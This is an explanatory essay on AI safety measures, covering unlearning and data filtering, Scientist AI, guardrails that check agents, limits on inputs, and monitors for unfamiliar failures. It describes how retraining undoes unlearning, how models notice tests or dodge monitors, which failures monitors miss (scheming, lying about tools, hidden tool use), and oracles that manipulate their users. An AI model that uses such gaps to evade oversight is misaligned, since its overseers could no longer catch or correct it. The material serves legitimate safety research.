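Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons, while the filtered models still lacked the weapons knowledge. A customer could therefore restore an unlearned ability by accident. Rathi and Radford found a similar weakness in RMU. Their largest RMU model caught up with an unfiltered model after training on only a thirteenth as much medical text as the model trained with blanks needed. Under every method, larger models recovered faster relative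 to their original training, but RMU lost its protection fastest.

This is probably because unlearning mostly suppresses an ability and leaves in place the parts of the network that produce it, while a filtered model has to build those parts from scratch.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

When developers filter training data, catching more harmful documents means losing more harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. They propose training the model on all the documents while controlling which parts of the network learn from them.

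The developer first reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training on text labeled "unwanted" changes only that part. During training on text labeled "safe", the developer switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabeled text can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

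This method tolerates missing labels because once the reserved part begins to specialize, it tends to absorb unlabeled text on the same subject too. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

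They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject, compared with 13 million after RMU. With a filter that removed only biology articles, the figure was 85 million. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science raised it to 92 million, but damaged the model's knowledge of those neighboring subjects more. The new method slowed general learning by about 5–6%.

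In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four modules allow 16 combinations, so a developer could train the model once and offer 16 versions of it. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version.

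The modules closely matched filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and did better than filtering when the researchers labeled only half of the data. In that case, the model without the relevant modules was about as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Even 60% leaves a good deal of ability, so the model may still be unsafe. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

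All of these models are small by current standards. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more of the target ability as models grew, as did Roland and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also cites a study in which a form of filtering did not work for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

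The question will take time to settle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments on training data as expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. Researchers have to train a new model to test each change.

### Removing text about AI systems

Some researchers want to use filtering against misaligned behavior as well as weapons. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers on how an AI system could deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford mention filtering text about how people monitor AI systems and about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that testers set up. An AI system that knew less about these things might find it harder to recognize a test or avoid a monitor, which would lower p, its chance of success in the threshold model.

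Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of removing text about AI from training data. For one model with 6.9 billion parameters, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including science fiction about evil machines, which removed 9.3% of the main training data. They trained other models of the same size on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

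Each model then answered questions in the role of an AI assistant. Each question described a situation, such as the assistant designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training data | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
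|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering most text about AI out of a small model's training data did little harm to its general abilities, at least those measured by seven standard tests. After further training to make the models useful assistants, the filtered one averaged 48% on these tests and the unfiltered one 49%. The models with good examples averaged 45–47%.

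However, the experiment measured which answers the models chose, and a model that prefers the aligned answer can still know how to carry out the other one. The good examples worked much better than filtering, but they shaped the model's objectives without restricting its capabilities. They often described an AI system considering a harmful action before rejecting it, which gave the model more information about power-seeking. Using good examples therefore partly conflicts with filtering, since developers cannot easily teach a model to turn down chances to gain power while keeping it from learning that such chances exist.

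Further training reduced the difference but did not remove it. When researchers also instructed the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. According to the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, Anthropic has begun training its models on documents that show an AI assistant doing the right thing in difficult situations.

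Ignorance could also make some problems worse. In a forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader suggested that a model that had never read about reward hacking (getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated) might do it less often at first. But if the model did it anyway and was rewarded, it would have less background knowledge to help it recognize the mistake and correct itself. A model without knowledge of AI would also be a poor safety researcher, which matters because Carlsmith hopes that weaker systems will help make later ones safe.

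Tice and colleagues still see a use for removing some details, such as how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A developer could teach a model what good behavior looks like and leave out technical descriptions of how people check for it.

### What a model can work out for itself

A model may be able to reconstruct some of what a filter removed. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that image generators produced some unsafe images even when their training data contained none that a classifier considered unsafe. This still happened with stricter classifiers and different definitions of "safe", possibly because the generators combined features of harmless images.

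Detailed facts are harder for a model to reconstruct than general knowledge. Someone who has read widely about biology still cannot deduce the results of a laboratory experiment that nobody has described to them. But much of the knowledge that would help an AI system seek power is general. A model that has read about school exams, bank audits and police stings could guess that companies test AI systems and sometimes set traps for them. Details such as which test questions a company uses and where its monitors run are better candidates for removal, because the model could not guess them.

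The model can also learn from its surroundings. For example, a model that works as a programmer for the company that built it may come across the code that records its actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that leading models are starting to reliably show that they can use information about themselves and their circumstances, which allows them to behave differently during tests. Filtering the training data would not remove clues in the test itself.

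A model may even be able to tell which subject is missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford found that the internal activity of their filtered models distinguished medical text from other text almost as well as that of unfiltered models, though the filtered models had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Recognizing medical text was useful because the model trained with blanks learned to refuse about twice as many medical questions as an unfiltered one. By analogy, a model might recognize oversight of AI as a subject it knows strangely little about. The experiment did not test whether a model would draw any conclusion from such a gap.

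### Why planning and persuasion are harder to isolate than facts

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering seemed to work for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as using abusive language. They suggest this is because answering a technical question about a virus requires precise information that only a small share of documents contain, while a model can become abusive without any particular document.

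Planning and persuasion are abilities rather than tendencies, but examples of them are also spread throughout the training data. People try to persuade each other in advertisements, job applications, court judgments, love letters and restaurant reviews. A filter that removed all of this text would remove much of what teaches a model to write for people. The model could still learn from the remaining text what people want and fear, which is a large part of knowing how to persuade them.

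A model may be able to learn to plan without any text. The Sokoban agents in the previous section learned to plan from rewards alone. When a company trains a model by trial and error on long programming tasks, the model can also become better at planning, and filtering documents about planning out of its training data would not prevent this.

Developers could instead try to control where the model stores what it learns from rewards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies this idea to models with 8 billion parameters. The method adds small components to a finished model, directs the learning of unwanted behavior into some of them, and then deletes those. The monitors that identify the behavior can miss some kinds of cases, but they do need to detect others. Planning to gain power uses the same skill as planning a product launch, so a monitor that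 flagged all planning would also flag work the developer wanted.

Cybersecurity raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a programmer has to find a security flaw before fixing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this overlap between useful and harmful abilities among the unsolved problems of data filtering. Roland and colleagues think that no method may be able to separate two abilities cleanly if they overlap enough. A classifier can also miss text that would improve a model's ability in a subject, because it usually looks for text about that subject instead.

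Developers can therefore make a model ignorant of particular viruses, and perhaps of particular monitoring methods. They have no comparable way to make it good at managing a company but bad at planning to take one over.

### Abilities gained after training

A system that learns during use can gain new ways to seek power, so Carlsmith argues that practical alignment may require controlling how much the system improves through its inputs. People must separately guard against changes that bypass those inputs, such as retraining.

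Conversations don't change a model whose parameters stay fixed, but what it can do still depends on what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions based on 1,000 research abstracts, and the models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of protections withstood both retraining and extra documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model may also regain missing abilities by searching online.

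O'Brien and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a person with a search tool could find the same information without the model. This is a reasonable point about people who misuse AI, but it does not help if the AI system is seeking power for itself, because then the system itself benefits from the search.

The table compares common ways of extending a model after its original training.

| Addition | What changes | How long it lasts | Effect on a removed ability |
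|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text available for one task | Until the task ends | Can supply missing facts |
| Memory | Notes the model can reread | Until someone deletes them | Can collect missing facts over time |
| Tools | The information and actions within reach | While the model has access | Can supply facts or do the work |
| User fine-tuning | The parameters of one copy | For the life of that copy | Undoes unlearning quickly and filtering slowly |
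| Continual learning | The parameters, during use | Until someone restores an earlier version | Could restore the ability without anyone intending it |

These additions can greatly improve a model. In the programming contests, fine-tuning more than doubled the olympiad score of Nvidia's small model, and most of the gain in OpenAI's specialized model came from a procedure for choosing answers that did not change the parameters. Testing the models without these additions would not have revealed either gain.

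Continual learning is the hardest addition to control, because ordinary use changes the model's parameters. Evidence from other kinds of late training suggests that even small amounts can matter. Tice and colleagues gave one model examples of good AI behavior only in the last 1% of its original training. After assistant training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for a model that had seen such examples throughout. Bad examples might work just as quickly. Harmless data can also make a model less safe. *No Safe Dose* found that further training on only safe images made every image generator tested more likely to produce unsafe ones, just as harmless encyclopedia text had undone circuit breaking.

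Leaving out these additions can make a system less useful or less efficient. A medical assistant with fixed parameters and no search tool could not use any research published after its training. An assistant without memory would have to reread a project's background in every session. With 50,000 words of background and 200 sessions, it would read 10 million words. With 1,000 words of saved notes, it might need to read only 200,000.

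Developers can keep some of these benefits without letting the model's parameters change during use. The model can store its memory as ordinary text, which people can inspect and delete. Text is easier to check than a change spread across billions of parameters, but people would have to read it, and notes that look harmless individually might still add up to something important.

Developers can also update the parameters at fixed intervals and treat every update as a new model. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes two weeks. A system that learns every day will be 14 versions ahead of the tested one by the time the results arrive. If the developer instead updates it once a month and waits for the results before each release, customers will always use a tested version, but its knowledge will be between two and six weeks old.

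## Systems that answer questions but do not act

Developers can't easily remove the ability to plan from a general model, but they can try to build a system that answers questions without pursuing any outcome in the world. People would decide what to do with the answers. Unlike Drexler's bounded services, the system could take questions on any subject.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing such a system, describes agency as a combination of intelligence, the means to act, and the pursuit of goals. It wants to keep the intelligence and limit the other two. Cutting an agent off from the means to act is a deployment restriction, while designing a system that has no goals is a capability restriction and is more ambitious.

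### Tool AI and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in 2012. Karnofsky's main example, which Gwern Branwen quotes in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent may do the same calculation to find the best action, but it then carries out the action instead of only displaying it. Karnofsky argued that such a tool would have no reason to trick anyone, and that a very capable one could help people work out how to make AI safe.

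The same separation makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. A system that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone adds a program that plays the highest-rated move.

An oracle is an AI system confined to answering questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how to control one. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle might have goals. Bostrom later pointed out that an oracle whose goal was to give correct answers might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. People could also misuse a perfectly safe oracle.

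Both proposals rely on people to judge the answers. Gwern notes that people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it, and cites Armstrong's warning that a summary of a plan might leave out its main drawback.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, wants to prevent an oracle from developing goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI with two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose the data give one theory a 70% chance of being right and a rival theory 30%. If the first implies a 90% chance that a drug works and the second implies 20%, the system should answer 69%.

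The proposal gives Scientist AI three uses: helping human researchers, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping people build superintelligence more safely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the question-answering part in mathematical detail. Their Predictor receives a statement, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might give a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

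Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here y is the statement and x is the context. P₀ is a broad set of starting beliefs that favors simple explanations, and Dₙ is a fixed collection of n observations. The posterior is what someone with those starting beliefs should conclude from the observations. Nobody can calculate it exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it.

To build the Predictor, developers would first have to relabel the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person would, and Bengio and colleagues worry that they pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers would record measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of programs as facts, and nearly everything else as claims that someone made. For example, they would record a web page claiming that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward as the true statement that the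 Flat Earth Society made this claim.

The system then has to explain why people said what they did. A component called the Explainer suggests possible reasons, one of which must be that the claim is true, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Users could then ask what shape the Earth is, rather than what a person would say about it. In mathematics, the system can check its estimates against proven facts. In history or psychology, almost all the data are things people have said, so it is less certain that the system would learn to distinguish what is true from what people would say.

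### Training without rewarding consequences

A predictor can become more accurate by influencing the events it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier oracle proposals had this problem because they assumed developers would reward an oracle for its future accuracy. Such an oracle might lie now if the lie would get it more computing power, which would improve its later predictions.

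Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it may favor a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. Developers score the Predictor only on how well it fits the fixed data. They may not release two versions and keep whichever has better results. The data for a later model may include what happened after release, but only as ordinary observations.

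The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats an answer as something imposed on the world from outside and estimates what would follow. These forecasts matter when any of several answers would come true if the system gave it, as when voters would elect whichever candidate it named as the winner. A separate program, which people can inspect, chooses among those answers by published rules.

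The formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. Suppose a number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step, and any forecast that gives "up" a chance between 25% and 75% makes that the actual chance. All of these forecasts would be accurate, so a Predictor could choose among them to steer the number. But up and down are mirror images, and a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them alike. If it gives "up" a 70% chance when the number is 3, it must give "up" a 30% chance when the number is −3. It therefore cannot push the number toward 10 from both 3 and −3. It could still push the number toward zero, which is its own mirror image, so the requirement does not rule out all steering.

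Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained Predictor almost certainly would not have it, so they require it only of the training process. They concede that it would be hard to verify from a system's behavior.

### The formal safety argument

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate how likely some specified harm would be with the answer and without it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance of harm if the system releases that figure. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would withhold it.

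A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm above a limit the designers choose. The argument covers only harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate the risk many times in a coordinated way, or by a very large amount.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let C be the most that training can multiply this share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

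probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is that the share of dangerous Predictors in each group is at most C × R, so the average across groups is also at most C × R. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were also a trillion, the limit would be 1, which provides no protection. The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small enough, and nobody has measured either.

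The case for a small R is that coordinated errors are rare. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause, and a guardrail that wrongly treats flattery as harmless might make most of the 10,000 errors for that one reason. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors are of a kind that barely affects the training loss.

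The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal toward dangerous Predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards real-world results, but it does not show how much less.

The table separates what Bengio and colleagues prove from what they assume or argue informally.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within their model |
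| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if training cannot multiply the dangerous share without limit |
| C and R are small | Argued informally |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The Predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Assumed |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe with the guardrail | Assumed |

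The last assumption could fail because the data contain too little information about some hazard, or because the guardrail evaluates each answer separately. If 100 answers each raised the odds of harm by 5%, and their effects multiplied, together they would raise the odds about 130-fold.

Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Failing to find any would be only weak evidence that R is small, especially since random networks almost never predict well, so the low-loss groups that matter most are hard to sample.

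LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, groups of Predictors that interact, or agents that people build from Predictor. Even if the conclusion is right, users could still lose a great deal by having a system that does not act.

### Plans for a prototype

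No results from a working Scientist AI are available yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. In one experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, LawZero researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on one sentence, and the models could easily identify which sentence it was. This result is relevant to whether a model can tell that it is in training, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI design.

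Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, or retrain a strong existing model with the new objective and relabeled data. Retraining is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, which depends on starting with a random network. In either case, LawZero aims to show that the method makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

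At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, which Bengio considered enough for a proof of concept but not for a model to rival the largest ones. LawZero expected much more from governments. Bengio doesn't expect the method to cost much more than ordinary training at the same scale, because developers could keep the same kinds of neural network and most of the same training text, but nobody has tested this at scale.

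### Why agents might outperform tools

One reason Gwern gives for expecting agents to outcompete tools is that agents are better at acting. People who use a map usually want to get somewhere, and would rather have a car that takes them there than good directions. Waiting for a person also limits how fast a system can work. If human decisions take up half the time in a trading process, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the speed of the process.

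Involving people may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, people at first chose most moves themselves but later mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

Gwern's second argument is that agents also learn and think better than tools. A system that can choose its actions can decide which data to study, how long to spend on a problem, when to consult a database and which experiment to run next. In a medical trial, for example, researchers who review the results as they come in can often stop much earlier than those who fix the number of patients in advance. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has learned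 when acting is unhelpful.

This second argument uses a very broad idea of action. One of Gwern's examples is attention, which lets a neural network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, but a translation system with attention is still a tool. Systems that manage their own computation could therefore have much of the advantage Gwern describes without pursuing goals in the outside world.

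Recent results strengthen the argument. The o3 model learned some of its own contest strategies in training. OpenAI used thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, even though the solution was a proof, the kind of answer people would want from an oracle.

In reply, Bengio separates two questions: what to conclude from existing data, and which new data to collect. Scientist AI would answer the first directly. For the second, it could estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and people could run the most informative one. This would work well for a laboratory study that takes months, since human approval adds little delay, but less well for software experiments that an agent could run every few seconds.

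### A tool that recommends an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong describes another way a tool could lead to an agent. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, which include the tool itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This step might not be explicit in the plan, and it could be a side effect of something complicated.

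One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that kept going. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and that plan can still turn the tool into an agent. Armstrong could describe a simple setup in which this happened, but said the real question was how far the example applied to realistic systems.

The title makes a stronger claim than the argument requires. Google Maps can rank a route first without wanting anyone to take it, and a tool could likewise rank "make me an agent" first without wanting to become one. The danger is that a person might follow the advice. So far, companies have needed little persuading to turn language models into agents. They connect the models to tools and let them work through many steps because customers find this useful.

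### Work that requires planning

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives usefulness as one of the main reasons to expect AI systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Creating and selling a profitable product, for example, requires choosing actions for their results, often in unfamiliar conditions with few chances to learn by trial and error. It also requires understanding customers, suppliers and competitors. Smaller tasks such as booking flights benefit from some of the same abilities. But Carlsmith lists other tasks that may not need them, including translation and classifying proteins.

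A person could act on the system's answers. A company director might ask an oracle how customers would respond to each of five prices, then choose one and set it. This keeps much of an agent's usefulness when decisions are few and important, but less when the work takes thousands of small steps, such as editing a film or repairing a large program, because the person would have to carry out each one.

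The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, roughly measures how much work of this second kind agents can now do. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people have paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

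To see what such scores could mean for someone deciding whether to do without agents, suppose a freelancer needs 10 hours to finish a project with help from a system that only answers questions. The freelancer could instead give the project to an agent, spend an hour checking the result, and start over if it isn't good enough.

| Agent's success rate | Average hours of human work | Hours saved by using the agent |
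|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10.75 | −0.75 |
| 21% | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| 41.3% | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 7.0 |

On these assumptions, avoiding agents would have saved time in October 2025, but 13 months later it would have added about three hours to each project. It would add more if the freelancer could repair a failed attempt instead of discarding it, and less if checking took longer.

The index does not measure this loss directly, because it does not compare agents with people who use AI only for advice. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% probably comes from general improvements that would also make a question-answering system more useful. A score of 41.3% does not mean that agents can do 41.3% of all jobs, because the index tests separate projects, while many jobs involve continuing responsibilities and relationships with colleagues. The score also does not show whether an agent did anything harmful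 on the way to an acceptable result.

Finishing a freelance project may require a lot of planning but little strategic awareness. In principle, an agent could edit a film without knowing how to gain power over anyone. But the highest-scoring agents are general-purpose models that know a great deal about people and institutions, so customers who buy an agent for its planning also get that knowledge.

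### Using a predictor to check agents

LawZero's first aim is to make agents safer, since companies are unlikely to give them up. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a program would block the action if the risk was too high. Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own, but it would serve as a deployment restriction on agents that do.

A predictor trained differently from the agent might catch problems that a copy of the agent would miss or conceal. Bengio thinks the predictor could use less computing power than the agent because it would specialize in predicting harm, but admits that the agent could outwit a much weaker predictor. Building one as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing power needed for training.

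An agent might also learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. Bengio's solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and to keep the agent from relying on cases where the guardrail is unsure. LawZero's first product would monitor agents that other companies had already trained, so LawZero could not use this solution for them.

Bengio's longer-term plan is to build an agent from the predictor. For each possible action, a program would use the predictor to estimate how likely the action was to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and then choose the best one. Karnofsky's tools can easily be turned into agents in the same way, but Bengio hopes to keep the predictor's honesty. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for such an agent, but the 2026 safety argument covers only the predictor.

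## Keeping a system in situations like those it was tested in

Developers who build agents can limit the inputs those agents receive. Carlsmith points out that practical alignment is easier to secure the more a system's use resembles the conditions in which people have tested it. Ideally, every kind of input would be as common in use as it was in testing. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can fully arrange this, because the world changes, partly because of the system's own actions.

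### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer tests a system on n inputs, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs it will receive in use, and the system never misbehaves. If its failure rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, this limit is 0.0003, or 300 failures per million uses. A system that failed at that rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in its next 10,000 uses.

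The limit is weaker if use differs from testing. Suppose that 2% of the contracts used to test a contract-reviewing system were in French, and that a law firm whose contracts are all in French then buys it. French contracts are 50 times as common in the firm's work as in the tests. Only 200 of the 10,000 tests are relevant to the firm, so the limit rises from 0.03% to 1.5%. In general, if no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the limit after n tests is 3r/n.

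Testing sets no limit on the failure rate for inputs it didn't cover, since the system might fail on all of them. If these inputs make up a share u of real use, the overall limit is 3r/n + u.

| Clean tests | r | Share of use that testing never covered | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 15,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1% | 10,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% | 10,003 |

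In the last row, the developer has run a hundred times as many tests and gained almost nothing. Keeping the untested 1% away from the system would help far more.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that people notice every failure. Ten thousand rewordings of 50 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 50 tests. The limit also means little if users search for inputs that make the system fail. Someone who finds one can send it repeatedly, so an input that was one in a billion in testing may become common.

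### Ways of limiting inputs

The strictest method is a fixed task format. An AI system that reviews contracts might let users choose only from 40 standard contracts, 50 clauses and five questions, which makes 10,000 possible requests. The developer could test them all. If the system always gave the same answer to the same request, the developer would then know its response to every request it could receive. Adding a box for a 20-word comment would make testing every request impossible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different comments.

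Filters allow more freedom. A program checks each input and blocks those that look dangerous or fall outside the system's subject. The system can also refuse an unfamiliar input or hand it to a person, as the grid operators did when storms approached. Handovers require someone to remain available and able to do the job. If a hospital's system hands over 5% of 2,000 daily cases, the hospital needs staff for 100 cases a day, and those are likely to be the unusual ones.

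A system can perform poorly if it is allowed to try tasks in unfamiliar situations. In *OODBench* (2026), the older model GPT-4o scored 93% on ordinary images, 58% on a set of unfamiliar ones and 42% on a harder set.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Filters and handovers depend on software that can tell when something is unfamiliar. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such software protects language models. Commercial safety filters are trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a new one to test them on, so the researchers trained their own filters on a narrow set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure they had left out.

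The researchers began with a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and added two detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One uses a model trained on safe conversations to measure how improbable the words are. The other measures how far the guard model's internal activity is from its usual pattern. They set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of failures caught by monitors built on a model with 9 billion parameters.

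| Kind of failure | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 89.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3 | 70.0 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 51.4 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.6 |

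The guard model caught an average of 31% of failures across the seven unfamiliar kinds, and the detectors raised this to 39%. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, because theirs include the familiar failures. The detector based on unexpected words works poorly when only a few words in a long conversation are unusual, which is typical of lies about tools.

Larger models did better, but adding detectors helped more than increasing size. A monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and detectors did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger without them. Training on more kinds of failure clearly helped the guard model recognize scheming and hidden tool use when those were new to it, but made little difference for most other kinds.

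False alarms would burden reviewers. If 100 conversations in a million contained an unfamiliar failure, a monitor with these error rates would catch about 39 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A reviewer would find one real problem in roughly every 250 flags.

Harmless but unusual users would have more trouble. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model combined with the internal-activity detector flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many failures as before.

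The researchers count the Swahili flags as false alarms, which is reasonable for a monitor that looks for misbehavior. For a developer who wants to keep a system within its tested range, most of those flags would be correct, because nobody had tested the system in Swahili. Even if the system had handled all 20 added conversations safely, its failure rate in Swahili could still be as high as 14%. A detector can stop flagging a kind of input long before there is enough evidence that the system handles it safely.

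### Robotaxis and their operating limits

Robotaxis show what restricting a system's inputs can achieve when a company loosens the restrictions gradually and publishes the results. Each service's vehicles are approved for a certain set of roads, weather conditions and speeds, called the operational design domain. Within that domain they need no human driver, which the industry calls Level 4 automation.

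*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) has the most recent peer-reviewed results for Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars. It compares 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87–99%). Its crash rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 types of crash.

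Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and the company adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The rates in the table are crashes per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, humans | Serious-injury crashes, Waymo | Serious-injury crashes, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
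| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.15 |
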